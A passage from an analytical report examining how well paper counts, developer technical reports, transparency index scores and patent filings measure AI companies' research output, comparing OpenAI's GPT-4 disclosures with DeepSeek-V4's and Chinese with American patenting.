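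| | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All papers | 12,520 | 14,805 | 21,847 | 33,061 | 44,832 |
| Companies only | 729 | 822 | 1,219 | 1,902 | 2,594 |
| Companies with universities | 2,528 | 3,186 | 4,623 | 6,412 | 7,441 |
| Unclassified | 4,021 | 4,438 | 6,221 | 9,720 | 16,462 |
| Share with a known company author | 26% | 27% | 27% | 25% | 22% |

The number of papers by companies alone grew 3.6-fold, as did the total number of papers. The share with any known company author fell in 2024 and 2025, but the share that the model couldn't classify rose to 37% in 2025, and many of those papers had company authors too. Maganur and Kejriwal checked 50 unclassified papers from each year by hand. In 2025, 38% of the sample involved a company, compared with 28% to 30% in 2021. If all the unclassified papers resembled the samples, companies took part in about 35% of the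 papers in 2021 and 36% in 2025.

The corrected figures are still rough. They show papers by companies alone more than doubling in 2024, but much of that increase comes from the samples, where such papers rose from three to seven out of 50. The long-run comparison is more reliable than the change in any one year.

Companies write many of their published papers with universities. Among the classified papers from 2025, there were almost three joint papers for every one by companies alone. In the unicorn study, 38% of company authors also held a post at a university or research institute. Academics need publications for their careers, so joint projects may still produce papers when a company would rather keep its own work private.

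*Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* uses the acknowledgements in papers at ten leading conferences to identify those that technology companies funded. The share of papers with this funding rose from 0.6% in 1998 to 11% in 2020, then fell to 9% in 2022, which the study reports as a 14% decline. It suggests that companies were turning to arXiv and their own websites, which are quicker and cheaper. Its examples are the reports on Meta's first Llama model and on GPT-4, but both appeared in 2023, after the data end.

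The study is weak evidence that competition over chatbots caused a retreat, because almost all the papers came before ChatGPT. The version of Scopus that the researchers used lacked NeurIPS, one of the field's most important conferences, so they had to substitute another. Authors sometimes forget to acknowledge funding, so the true share was probably higher throughout.

The evidence that company-funded papers were influential is stronger, although the study's headline comparison exaggerates their influence. Their median citation count was 86, compared with 44 for papers with other funding and ten for papers with none. The study also reports that 12% of company-funded papers had a high impact, compared with 4% and 2% for the other two groups. These percentages appear to be each group's h-index divided by its number of papers. The company-funded papers had an h-index of 570, meaning that 570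 of them had at least 570 citations each. Dividing by the number of papers favours small groups. Combining two sets of papers with identical citation counts would double the number of papers but raise the h-index by much less, so the percentage would fall even though no paper had become less influential.

The records suggest that companies overall publish more papers than they did in 2021, and about the same share of the field's papers. They can't rule out a sharp drop in publishing by the few frontier developers, whose output is too small to move the totals. If OpenAI had published 100 fewer papers in 2025, the number of company papers in the arXiv data would have fallen by only about 1%. Any change at the frontier is more likely to show in the papers' topics than in their number.

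### What companies still write about

Strauss and colleagues examined the subjects of 9,439 generative AI papers published between January 2020 and March 2025 by five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six leading American universities. They used a language model to identify research on safety and reliability from titles and abstracts and sort it into eight topics. For OpenAI and Anthropic, they included research posts from the companies' websites as well as papers, but left out system cards and product announcements.

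With fractional counting, which splits the credit for joint work, the five companies published 1,527 papers and the universities 3,578. But the company papers averaged about 78 citations, compared with about 22 for the university papers. OpenAI had 64 papers and Anthropic 62, or about one a month each over a little more than five years, although Anthropic didn't exist for the first year.

Safety was a minority subject even at the companies, which contributed to 383 safety and reliability papers, or 15% to 18% of their generative AI output. (The figure is a range because it is unclear whether the study's count of all generative AI papers includes those on safety.) The share for universities was 12% to 13%. Companies as a group therefore still publish plenty of research on other subjects, even though Anthropic holds back its findings about capabilities. Sorting papers by topic doesn't show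 how useful that research would be to a rival, because a paper on a slightly better way to compress models and one that explained how to train a frontier model would both be classed as capabilities research.

Within safety research, the companies increasingly concentrated on alignment (training models to behave as their developers intend) and on testing and evaluation. Both mostly concern a model before its release. Research on ethics and bias had come to depend on academics. Only 4% of company papers and 6% of university papers dealt with high-stakes uses and problems such as medical and financial advice, persuasion, misinformation or copyright.

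Strauss and colleagues conclude that corporate labs "severely neglect" the risks of AI in everyday use. The publication record doesn't support a conclusion that strong. Companies have records of users' conversations, reports of safety incidents and internal test results that they rarely share. A developer could be privately studying how often its chatbot gives dangerous medical advice, and the possibility of lawsuits would give it a reason to keep the results private. Strauss and colleagues describe these incentives and cite evidence that companies increasingly keep findings internal. Their data are good evidence that the public knows little about these problems, but much weaker evidence of how hard the companies are working on them.

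### Academic papers that test older models

University researchers have filled part of the gap by testing the models that companies release. Their papers add to the count of AI research, but often describe systems that are no longer the best available. For *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) searched OpenAlex for papers on language models published between January 2022 and April 2026. Of the 112,303 records they found, 18,574 were papers that evaluated these models in areas such as medicine, law, coding and education.

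The study compared the model tested in each paper with the best model available to the public at the time of the test. It measured the gap in points on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into a single score for each model and gives GPT-5 a score of 150. In the September 2026 version, the median gap across 12,668 papers was 10.45 points. This is about a third larger than the difference between Claude 3.7 Sonnet (142.0) and Claude Opus 4.5 (149.9), which Anthropic released nine months apart in 2025. The gap widened by 4.07 points a year.

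Part of the gap arises because a paper may take a year or more to appear, and part because researchers choose a smaller or cheaper model when a stronger one from the same family is available, such as GPT-4o mini instead of GPT-4o. Even with publication delays, the gap would stay the same if researchers always tested models of the same age and the frontier advanced at a steady rate. A widening gap implies that researchers are choosing older or weaker models relative to what is available, or that the frontier is moving faster.

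The 10.45-point gap is uncertain. Only 18.4% of the papers whose full text the researchers examined stated when the tests took place, so the researchers had to estimate the date for most papers. If an estimated date is too late, the gap will be too large, because the model is compared with rivals released after the test. Among the 746 papers that stated a date and tested a model with an ECI score, the median gap was only 3.52 points. That figure could be too low for the whole literature, since authors who record their dates may also choose models more carefully. Academic tests lag behind the frontier by either figure, but errors in the dates could affect the estimated trend as well as the size of the gap.

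A reader could take a result about a small model from 2024 as evidence of what AI can't do in 2026. After correcting for classification errors, Gringras and Salahshoor estimate that 52.5% of abstracts draw conclusions about "AI" in general instead of the particular models tested. Many papers also omit details that affect performance. Some recent models can use extra computation to reason before answering, but only 21.2% of full-text papers on such models disclosed whether this feature was on. Gringras and Salahshoor didn't repeat the tests with better models, so they can't tell how many conclusions would change.

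The comparison uses only publicly available models, so company secrecy is not the main reason for this lag. Cost, limited access and slow publication are plausible causes, though the researchers didn't test them. The measured gap also leaves out models that companies have built but not released. If companies' best internal models are better than their public ones, academic papers are further behind the true frontier than the study shows.

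### China and the United States

The AI Index provides the clearest example of paper and model counts ranking countries differently: China leads in papers and citations, but the United States leads in notable models. The Index's PDF and web editions give different model counts, but in both the United States has about 1.7 times as many as China. China had 2.4 times as many papers as the United States in 2024, so the United States produced about four times as many notable models per paper.

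Universities write most papers and companies build nearly all notable models, so counts of papers and of notable models largely describe different institutions. The mismatch between the two counts therefore need not come from American companies hiding their research, and it began before the recent turn to secrecy. In the data that Cottier and colleagues collected up to mid-2023, Huawei and Tencent ranked fourth and sixth among companies by number of papers, but Chinese companies generally received far fewer citations per author than Google or Microsoft. SenseTime, a computer-vision company, was an exception, with 37 citations per author each year compared with 26 at Microsoft. The largest training run that Baidu had disclosed used much less computation than GPT-4.

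Secrecy may have widened the difference since then, given that Chinese companies in the unicorn study published more consistently than American ones. But Megvii, which specialises in facial recognition, received more than a quarter of the citations in that study, so its record is poor evidence of how Chinese developers of large language models compare with OpenAI.

Cottier and colleagues warn that the counts may also miss much Chinese research because it appears in places that OpenAlex doesn't cover. China's lead in papers would then be even larger than it looks. Counts of models depend on disclosure too, since a list of notable models can include only those that outsiders know about. In the same study, Cottier and colleagues note that SenseTime didn't publicise many of its systems.

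## Technical reports, system cards and blog posts after GPT-4

When a frontier developer releases a model, it usually describes the model in documents it writes and publishes itself. A technical report can contain as much or as little detail as the developer wants, and nobody outside the company has to review it. A system card covers the model's tested capabilities, risks and safeguards. Some methods appear only in blog posts. Many of these documents reveal little about how the developer built the model, so adding them to a paper count captures less of the missing company research than one might expect.

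### What OpenAI disclosed about GPT-4

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) is the best-known example. It describes GPT-4 as a Transformer that learned to predict the next token from public and licensed data. OpenAI then adjusted the model with reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's judgements of its answers guide further training. The company withheld the model's size and other details of its architecture, the hardware, the training compute, how the dataset was built and the details of the training method. It cited competition and the safety implications of large models, and said it would share more with outside parties who could advise it on weighing these concerns against the scientific value of openness.

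The report does contain some research. Very large training runs are too expensive for developers to keep adjusting by trial and error, so OpenAI wanted to forecast GPT-4's performance from much smaller models. It fitted a curve to their results:

L(C) = aC^b + c

Here C is training compute and L is the loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text. The constant c is the loss that would remain however much compute a developer used, and a and b describe how quickly the rest shrinks. The smaller models used at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute, yet the curve accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss on a collection of OpenAI's own code that wasn't in the training data. OpenAI made the prediction shortly after the main run began.

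OpenAI also forecast how often GPT-4 would solve programming problems from the HumanEval test, this time using models trained with at most a thousandth of the compute. It set aside the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. The forecast was very accurate for the group that the report shows and almost as good for most of the others, but GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest group.

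Outsiders could learn from this that OpenAI had become good at forecasting the results of large training runs, an ability that would be valuable to any rival, but not how to do it themselves. OpenAI credits its infrastructure and optimisation methods without describing them, and its charts show compute only as a fraction of GPT-4's, not the actual amount.

OpenAI had disclosed much more about GPT-3 less than three years earlier. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) names 31 authors on its first page. It lists eight models, from 125 million to 175 billion parameters, with the number of layers, the batch size and the learning rate (how much each training step changes the parameters) for each. The largest has 96 layers. The paper also describes the training data, includes an appendix on compute, and names tests on which the model still struggled. A well-funded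 competitor could have used it as a starting point for a similar model, but GPT-4's report is much less useful for that purpose.

### GPT-4 and DeepSeek-V4, field by field

Some developers still publish the kind of detail that OpenAI gave for GPT-3. DeepSeek (2026) published a long report with its open-weight V4 models. The table compares what the report discloses about the larger model, V4-Pro, with what OpenAI disclosed about GPT-4. An ablation is an experiment that removes or changes one component to see how much it matters.

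| Field | GPT-4 | DeepSeek-V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture | A Transformer, with no further details | 61 layers, with settings for the main components |
| Parameters | Withheld | 1.6 trillion, of which 49 billion are active for each token |
| Training tokens | Withheld | 33 trillion |
| Training compute | Withheld | About 10²⁵ operations, by calculation |
| Data sources | Public and licensed data | Categories such as code, mathematics and web pages |
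| Post-training method | Named but not described | Specialist models merged into one, with the formula |
| Ablations | Exam scores with and without post-training | Comparisons with models that differ in several ways |
| Negative results | A missed forecast and test questions found in the training data | Unstable training and lower scores on some tests |

GPT-4 is three years older than V4, so the table can't show how much closed developers disclose in 2026. But OpenAI hadn't become noticeably more open by 2025. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) checked what 13 companies disclosed about their flagship models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google earned no credit for disclosing the size of the training data or the compute used in the final training run for o3, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5, respectively. OpenAI and Anthropic each satisfied at most three of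 the 34 criteria on data, compute and other resources used to build a model.

DeepSeek disclosed enough to estimate V4-Pro's training compute. The model is a mixture of experts, so each token passes through only a few of the network's many specialised parts, which together have 49 billion active parameters. At six operations per active parameter per token, training on 33 trillion tokens takes about 9.7 × 10²⁴ operations, roughly half of the 2 × 10²⁵ that outsiders have estimated for GPT-4. The true figure is higher, because this calculation covers only the initial training and leaves out some of the computation needed to process long passages.

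The report also explains the model's main technical advance, a way to handle very long texts with less computation and storage. A Transformer normally stores information about every earlier token and uses all of it. V4-Pro alternates between two kinds of layer that compress this store. The first kind merges every four entries into one and uses only the 1,024 merged entries that seem most relevant. The second merges every 128 entries into one and uses all the merged entries, about 7,800 for a million tokens. DeepSeek estimates that, at that length, V4-Pro needs 27% of the computation per token and 10% of the storage that its predecessor, V3.2, needed.

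After the initial training, DeepSeek trained more than ten specialist models in areas such as mathematics and coding, then taught a single model to imitate them. It minimises

L = Σ wᵢ × D(π ‖ πᵢ)

where π is the single model's set of probabilities for the next token, πᵢ is specialist i's, D measures the difference between them and wᵢ is the weight given to that specialist. The single model writes the text on which DeepSeek compares them, so it learns from its own mistakes. DeepSeek says that the usual shortcut, which estimates the difference from only the token the model chose, often makes training unstable.

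DeepSeek also describes problems that a company might prefer to hide. The loss jumped suddenly and repeatedly during training, and going back to an earlier point helped only for a while. The company traced the jumps to extreme values in the expert layers and found two remedies, but concedes that it doesn't understand why they work. The new base model also scored lower than V3.2's on BigCodeBench, a programming test, with 59.2 compared with 63.9.

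DeepSeek discloses almost as little about its training data as OpenAI did about GPT-4's. It gives broad categories but neither the proportions nor the names of most sources, even though it credits better data for part of the improvement. The downloadable weights don't reveal these details either.

### Which details identify an advance

Test scores and training compute together can show whether a developer has become more efficient. GPT-4 scored 86.4% on MMLU, a broad test of academic and professional knowledge, compared with 70.0% for its predecessor, GPT-3.5. Without knowing the compute behind each model, a reader can't tell how much of the gain came from better methods rather than a bigger training run.

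Readers need details of the architecture, data or post-training to identify the advance itself, depending on where the improvement occurred. They need ablations to work out how much each change contributed, and even DeepSeek's report is of limited help with this. The smaller V4 model uses 13 billion active parameters, about a third as many as V3.2, yet its base version beats V3.2's on most of DeepSeek's tests. DeepSeek attributes this to the combined improvements in architecture, data and training. It also says that it kept many components because preliminary tests had supported them, and that it still has to work out which are essential. The papers it cites for individual components may contain some of the missing evidence.

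### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

Wan and colleagues compile the most systematic record of what developers disclose, an index that scores each company on 100 questions, with one point for each sufficient disclosure. Of the questions, 34 cover the resources used to build the model, 30 cover the model and its release, and 36 cover what happens once people use it. Two researchers score each answer independently. In 2025 they agreed 89.4% of the time and settled the rest by discussion. The companies could then correct or add to the record, which raised their scores by an average of 9.7 points.

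The average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to 40 in 2025. That year, Meta fell from 60 to 31 and the French company Mistral from 55 to 18. One passage lists Meta's score as 28, but only 31 fits the reported change and the average. OpenAI lost 14 points, Google six, Anthropic five and Amazon two. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, while xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney scored 14 each.

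The fall partly reflects changes in the index. Wan and colleagues kept only nine questions unchanged, adapted 36 from earlier ones and added 55. They also made some criteria stricter. A company could previously earn a point for describing a model's capabilities as vaguely as "text generation", but it now has to list the capabilities it specifically tried to improve during post-training.

The set of companies scored also changed. At least nine of the 13 had also been scored in 2024, and those nine averaged about 49 in 2025. The other four, including xAI and Midjourney, lowered the overall average by more than eight points. Some companies on the 2024 list were not scored in 2025, which also affects the comparison.

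Who gathered the information also changed. In 2024 all 14 companies submitted reports, disclosing new information on an average of 16.6 questions. Only seven did so in 2025, and Wan and colleagues compiled the records of the other six from public material. Mistral was one of the six, so some of its 37-point fall may reflect its choice not to take part. Meta's fall is harder to explain this way because it submitted a report both times, though the questions still differed.

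Disclosure did decline in some cases. AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, disclosed in 2024 that its flagship model had taken 6 × 10²³ operations to train, but it didn't disclose the equivalent figure in 2025. Comparing one company's disclosures across years in this way gives better evidence of growing secrecy than the 18-point fall in the average, which combines too many changes to measure it. The 2025 scores are more useful for seeing how little companies disclose now. Only IBM and Writer, which sells AI to businesses, disclosed the compute used in their final training runs.

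The total score is also a poor guide to how much research a company shares. Anthropic scored 46 and DeepSeek 32, mostly because Anthropic disclosed more about usage, safeguards and monitoring. But DeepSeek scored higher on the questions about compute (44% to Anthropic's 0%) and on basic information about the model (75% to 25%), so someone looking for technical advances would learn more from DeepSeek.

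IBM's disclosures show how fuller accounts could improve studies of research effort. The company estimated that its Granite 3 8B model cost $10 million: $4 million for processing data, and $2 million each for experiments to choose training settings, the final pre-training run, and post-training and related experiments. An outsider who estimated only the cost of the final pre-training run would have counted a fifth of the total. Frontier developers may divide their spending differently, but they don't publish comparable figures. Granite is far smaller than their models, so IBM probably has less to lose by being open.

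### How missing figures create a false trend

In Stanford HAI's AI Index, the highest reported parameter counts have stayed near 1 trillion for about three years. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have stopped disclosing the sizes of several of their most resource-intensive models, so Stanford HAI says the flat trend probably understates actual growth. Estimates of training compute continued to rise over the same period.

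OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have also withheld dataset sizes and training times for several large models. Developers that still report these figures have trained leading models on tens of trillions of tokens, in some cases for more than 100 days. Undisclosed compute also makes it harder to compare countries. American models appear to use more compute than Chinese ones, but Stanford HAI says it can't fully substantiate this for recent years because American developers haven't reported their compute directly.

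In 2020, notable models were about as likely to come with open-source training code as with no training code. By 2023 developers were withholding the code for most models, and the gap has widened since. Code matters to outsiders because written descriptions of a method often leave out small choices that affect the result.

### Why these documents make poor bibliometric data

Databases built for papers don't handle company documents consistently. *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) cites DeepSeek's V2 and V3 reports by their arXiv addresses, but it cites the V4 report, which is also on arXiv, by the address of the model's Hugging Face page. For Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, it cites a model card without an address. A program that finds citations by looking for arXiv numbers would count the citations of V2 and V3 but miss the citation of V4.

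The same report can also be cited with different authors. *Instella-MoE Technical Report* cites DeepSeek's V4 report with DeepSeek-AI as the only author, but *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on how models work internally, lists dozens of individuals after the company's name. DeepSeek names its staff in an appendix. OpenAI likewise listed individual contributions at the end of the GPT-4 report and asked people to cite it under the company's name. A study that uses the number of authors to measure research effort could therefore count one author or a large team for the same document.

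The references in DeepSeek's own report show how a citation database could easily fail to link a method to its source. DeepSeek credits on-policy distillation, the method it used to merge its specialists, to a 2024 paper and a 2025 post on the blog of the AI company Thinking Machines Lab. The reference list gives the company's name as "T. M. Lab", as if it were a person. The entry for Muon, the optimiser that adjusts most of V4's parameters during training, lists authors but no journal or web address. Both methods were important to V4, one of the year's strongest open models.

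The index team also found that disclosures were scattered. It searched company websites, code repositories, model cards and regulatory filings for the six companies that hadn't submitted reports, and had an AI agent search the same kinds of material. On average, the agent found relevant information that the researchers had missed on 13 questions per company, and missed information that they had found on eight. It also returned irrelevant material, so people had to check its results. The team missed this much despite working for weeks on six companies, so a routine database search will probably miss more.

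Documents on developers' websites can also be hard to date. arXiv keeps earlier versions of a paper and shows when each one appeared, but a developer can change a page on its own website without leaving any visible record. An analyst who visits later may read a corrected or shortened document and assume that it dates from the model's release. A database might also count the same work twice. For example, DeepSeek released its R1 report on arXiv in January 2025, and *Nature* published a version later that year.

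Technical reports aren't peer reviewed, so nobody outside the company has to approve the tests or conclusions. DeepSeek compared V4-Pro with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 on 30 Chinese office tasks of its own design, and says its model won or tied 63% of the time. It also surveyed 85 of its own developers and researchers, and 52% said V4-Pro was ready to be their main coding model. These results may be accurate, but an independent reviewer would probably have asked for a test and users from outside the company.

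Companies also choose which results to emphasise. In the opening summary of its report, DeepSeek says that V4-Pro surpassed Gemini 3.1 Pro on two tests with a million tokens of text. The summary doesn't mention that Claude Opus 4.6 beat both models on these tests, scoring 92.9 to V4-Pro's 83.5 on one and 71.7 to 62.0 on the other. The report's results table includes these scores, and DeepSeek acknowledges one of the two defeats later in the text.

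Selective disclosure is common across the industry. In the transparency index, 12 of the 13 companies published tests of their models' capabilities, but only AI21 Labs and IBM supplied the code and prompts that outsiders would need to repeat them. None disclosed how much of the test material also appeared in the training data. Only four published the results of pre-release risk tests when the model came out. Wan and colleagues suggest that capability scores help companies sell products, while risk results could expose them to lawsuits.

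### What a count would gain by including them

Counting these documents would at least capture the frontier developers' main releases. According to Stanford HAI, OpenAI released 19 notable models in 2025 and Anthropic released seven. OpenAI had been publishing about one generative AI paper a month, so adding one document for each notable model would more than double its yearly count but barely change the field's total.

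Some of these documents also contain methods that other companies use. DeepSeek used two remedies for unstable training, and one of them, limiting the size of certain values inside the network, came from the model card for OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models. A count that excluded model cards would miss that contribution.

Counting each document once would treat the GPT-4 report and the DeepSeek-V4 report as equal contributions. DeepSeek's report contains a new design for long texts, a way to merge specialist models, methods for stabilising training and a good deal of engineering, each of which could have been a separate paper. OpenAI's report gives evidence that its forecasting worked but doesn't explain how. Adding technical reports to a paper count would therefore credit OpenAI with an advance that nobody else could use, while understating how much DeepSeek had shared.

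Counting citations wouldn't correct this imbalance. Researchers who test a model or compare their own work with it often cite its technical report, whether or not they learned anything from it. The report for a popular closed model could therefore collect thousands of citations while revealing almost nothing about the model's design. Those citations would be a reasonable measure of how widely researchers use the model, but not of how much the company has contributed to public knowledge.

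Even a complete collection of these documents would omit the methods that developers leave out of their reports, most of their failed experiments and any research unconnected to a release. Counting the documents would also make companies with frequent releases look more productive. A developer that wrote a document for each of three small updates would appear to have done three times as much research as one that put the same improvements into a single model.

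### What developers must disclose by law

New laws could fill some of these gaps, but most of the technical detail they require goes to regulators rather than the public. The European Union's AI Act has imposed duties on developers of general-purpose models since August 2025. The most important public disclosure it requires is a summary of each model's training data, using a template from the EU's AI Office. Wan and colleagues expect this requirement to improve transparency because training data are among the things companies disclose least.

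The Act also requires developers to keep technical documentation on matters such as a model's architecture, number of parameters, training process and compute. They must give it to the AI Office on request, but they don't have to publish it. A voluntary Code of Practice, which companies can follow to show that they comply, encourages them to consider making some of this documentation public. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Mistral, OpenAI and Writer had signed the whole code by the time of the 2025 index, and xAI had signed part of it. Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba hadn't signed, although the Act applies to any company that offers its models in the EU.

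The eight signatories scored an average of 11.2 points more than the other five companies. This is weak evidence that the code made them more open, because the code came out while Wan and colleagues were already collecting data. Most of the difference came from questions about how people use the models and how companies oversee that use, and these questions have little to do with research methods.

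California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act mainly concerns safety. It requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, publish a report with each new frontier model, and tell the state about critical safety incidents. It doesn't require them to publish a model's architecture or training methods.

The EU's public summaries may help outsiders see when a developer starts using a new kind of data, but they won't reveal a better architecture or training method. It's also uncertain how much detail companies will include. The EU could impose penalties under its rules only from August 2026, eight months after the index appeared, so the index's scores can't show whether the threat of fines has made companies disclose more.

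## Patents as a record of unpublished work

Unlike these laws, patent law requires a company that wants a patent to publicly describe its invention in enough detail for a skilled person to reproduce it. In return, the company can stop others from using the invention for about twenty years. Patents could therefore reveal research that never became a paper, but OpenAI and Anthropic file few of them, and most of OpenAI's cover product features.

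### How a patent reveals an invention

The specification, the longest part of a patent, explains what the inventors built. The claims at the end define what the owner can stop others from doing. A product infringes a claim only if it has every feature the claim lists, as IPKat's *OpenAI's large language model (LLM) patents* (2024) explains. The specification usually covers much more than the claims, so it is the better place to look for unpublished research.

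Patent offices normally publish an application 18 months after the company first files it. Examiners may take years longer to decide whether to grant a patent. The invention must be new and not obvious, but it doesn't have to work better than existing methods. *What Is OpenAI Actually Patenting?* (2026), an analysis by the commercial patent firm PatentVest, reports that many of OpenAI's specifications say a method saves computation but give no measurements.

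Patent applications usually stay secret for 18 months, which makes recent counts hard to interpret. In mid-2026, *IFI Insights* (2026), a report by the patent-data company IFI Claims, put the number of AI applications filed worldwide in 2025 at 209,518. Most applications first filed that year would still have been secret. IFI Claims may have counted applications published in 2025, or follow-ups to earlier filings, which can become public sooner because their 18 months run from the first filing. Either way, the 2025 figures probably describe mostly inventions from 2024 or earlier. A fast grant can also make a patent public early, and OpenAI has sought unusually fast grants, according to Private Law Theory's *OpenAI's granted large language model (LLM) patents*.

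Analysts must also decide which patents concern AI. IFI Claims identifies them by keywords and the classification codes that patent offices assign. The World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), a United Nations agency, counts patent families, which group the filings on one invention in different countries. Generative AI accounts for 8.7% of AI patent families by WIPO's count and 23% of AI applications by IFI Claims' count.

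The classification can be very inaccurate for a single company. *OpenAI*, a profile from Georgetown University's Emerging Technology Observatory, classes only 56% of OpenAI's patents as related to AI and none as language processing, but IFI Claims finds that OpenAI mostly patents language technologies.

Patent counts by owner can credit a company with research it bought. OpenAI owns 69 patent families by PatentVest's count but filed only 49 of them itself. It acquired 16 with the chip start-up Rain Neuromorphics and four with the database company Rockset, both in 2024. Some of the acquired families go back to 2018, about four years before OpenAI's own first filing.

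### Why developers keep training methods secret

*Protecting Their Intellectual Assets* (Cohen, Nelson and Walsh, 2000) reports a 1994 survey of 1,478 research laboratories at American manufacturers. Managers estimated the share of their innovations that each form of protection had effectively guarded. For new products, secrecy and a head start over competitors each scored just over 50%, and patents scored lowest of the main methods. For new production processes, secrecy scored clearly highest, and patents scored even lower than they had for products.

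Training a model is a process in this sense. Competitors can buy and inspect a product, but they rarely see how the manufacturer made it. This also makes a process patent hard to enforce, because the owner can't easily tell who is using the process. If Google patented a better way to order its training data, it would have little chance of discovering that OpenAI was using the method.

Competitors could also learn the method from a patent. In the survey, 24% of respondents gave disclosure as their main reason for not patenting a recent invention. The most commonly cited reason was that competitors could legally invent around a patent. Cohen and colleagues suggest that disclosure worries firms most when competitors can invent around the patent. A rival that reads how a training method works may find a variation that the claims don't cover.

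Software patents carry a further risk in the United States, where nobody can patent an abstract idea. Applicants have to tie a method to specific components and steps, and PatentVest considers some of OpenAI's claims vulnerable to challenge as too abstract. IPKat found the claims in OpenAI's granted American patents remarkably broad. The two assessments are compatible, since broad claims are often easier to challenge.

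The 1994 survey is old and covered only manufacturers. Mezzanotti and Simcoe, in *Innovation and Appropriability*, used a representative sample of American firms from 2008 to 2015 and again found that firms considered patents less important, on average, than other forms of protection. But large firms and high-tech firms made more use of intellectual property in general, so a secretive company may also patent heavily. Cohen and colleagues note that their percentages treat all innovations alike, so patents might protect only a tenth of a firm's innovations but most of their value.

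Firms also file patents for reasons beyond preventing copying. Cohen and colleagues found that firms in industries with complex products, such as semiconductors, often used patents to force rivals to negotiate. OpenAI has pledged to use its patents only defensively. In April 2026, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft, IBM and the drug company Genentech set up a shared pool of foundational AI patents to reduce legal disputes (Scherer, 2026, *Foundational AI patent commons may add fuel to race for market leadership*). A rise in filings may therefore reflect legal strategy more than research.

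### The Transformer patent

Google both published and patented the Transformer, so the two records can be compared. According to the record of Google's Canadian patent (2023), the company first filed an application on 23 May 2017. *Attention Is All You Need* (2017) came out the next month. The Canadian application became public on 29 November 2018, 18 months and six days after the first filing.

If Google had never written the paper, outsiders would have had to wait for the patent application to be published. OpenAI released its first GPT model in June 2018, before the application came out.

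The patent's abstract describes a system that generates an output sequence from an input sequence. The system uses an encoder, a neural network that processes the input. *Attention-based decoder-only sequence transduction neural networks* (Goodrich, Kaiser and colleagues, 2020) is Google's separate patent application for a version with only a decoder, the part that generates the output. GPT models use a decoder-only design.

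Google received one of its US patents on the original transformer design, Shazeer, Gomez and colleagues' *Attention-Based Sequence Transduction Neural Networks* (2020), in July 2020, and the Canadian version in October 2023. A count by grant date would therefore record this 2017 invention three years late in the United States and six years late in Canada.

In January 2024, Google filed another US patent application with the same title and the same eight inventors. An analyst could easily mistake it for new research.

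It is unclear whether Google earns anything from these patents, because companies often keep licences confidential. Google could benefit even without collecting a fee if the patents discouraged rivals from suing it.

### Patent counts by company

IFI Claims' figures for 2025 show how little the specialist AI developers patent:

| Company | AI applications worldwide | AI applications in the United States |
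|---|---|---|
| Samsung | 2,162 | 682 |
| Google | 1,672 | 671 |
| Microsoft | Under 1,672 | 585 |
| OpenAI | 35 | 27 |
| Anthropic | 8 | 7 |
| DeepSeek | None | None |
| xAI | None | None |

IFI Claims gives no 2025 figure for Meta. Neither Meta nor OpenAI had made the top ten in its previous rankings, according to Axios' *Google dominates AI patent applications* (2025).

OpenAI and Anthropic together account for 43 of the 209,518 applications, or 0.02%, but they released 27% of the notable models that Stanford HAI lists for 2025. Lily Iacurci of IFI Claims, quoted in Axios' *Patents for AI agents accelerate* (2026), says that some AI companies rely more heavily on trade secrets.

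Patent totals for OpenAI vary with what the analyst counts. WIPO's *Accelerating GenAI patenting activity* reports that OpenAI held 35 filings in total in late 2025, the same number that IFI Claims appears to give for that year alone. ETO counts 28 AI patents filed between 2015 and 2025. GreyB's *OpenAI Patents* (2026) counts 140 patents of all kinds, 46 of them granted. PatentVest counts 69 families, but these include separate American, European and international filings on the same methods, and PatentVest estimates that they cover only 34 to 36 distinct inventions. By any of these counts, OpenAI has far fewer patents than Google.

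A company can have few patents and still disclose its research, as DeepSeek does in its detailed technical reports. IFI Claims found no patents for DeepSeek in 2026, although a year earlier it had found one on constructing training data. Among the companies in ETO's dataset, OpenAI ranks 202nd for AI patents but first for citations per AI paper.

Having many patents also doesn't show that a company is near the frontier. SoftBank, the Japanese technology investor, published nearly 3,000 generative AI patent families in 2024 and 2025, more than any other applicant in WIPO's data. The top ten for 2025 in WIPO's *Top Generative AI Patent Trends in 2025* (2026) also includes the Chinese insurer Ping An and China's state electricity grid company, with Google seventh. IFI Claims, which defines generative AI differently and uses a different unit of counting, ranks Google first.

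### Patent counts by country

The AI Index counts 131,121 AI patents granted worldwide in 2024, up from 3,866 in 2010. China had 74.2% of them. The United States had 12.1%, down from a peak of 42.8% in 2015. The text gives the American total as 15,290, but the chart gives 15,920, which fits the percentage better, so the text may have two digits swapped. Stanford HAI takes the data from PATSTAT, the European Patent Office's database, and warns that patent standards differ between countries.

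China had about six times as many AI patents as the United States, a bigger lead than it has in papers. Adding patents to a paper count to capture unpublished company research would therefore move the result further from the ranking by notable models, which the United States leads. Counting only generative AI patents doesn't solve this problem, because China accounted for more than 43,000 patent families in 2024 and 2025, or about three-quarters of WIPO's world total, according to IPWatchdog's *China Figures Prominently in WIPO Report Showing Generative AI Patent Activity Tripling* (2026).

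American patents receive more than half of all the citations that later AI patents make to earlier ones. Stanford HAI notes that patents tend to cite others from the same country, but this alone can't explain the American lead, because China has many more patents to do the citing. Part of the lead may exist because American rules require applicants to tell examiners about relevant earlier work they know of, so American patents tend to have long lists of citations, many of them to other American patents. Stanford HAI also notes that researchers have questioned whether patent citations measure technological impact at all.

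The worldwide totals are no more reliable. IFI Claims counted 107,279 AI patents granted in 2025, according to Axios, up 83% over three years. That is 18% fewer than Stanford HAI counted for 2024, so comparing the two totals would suggest that AI patenting had fallen, even though both sources report growth.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic patent

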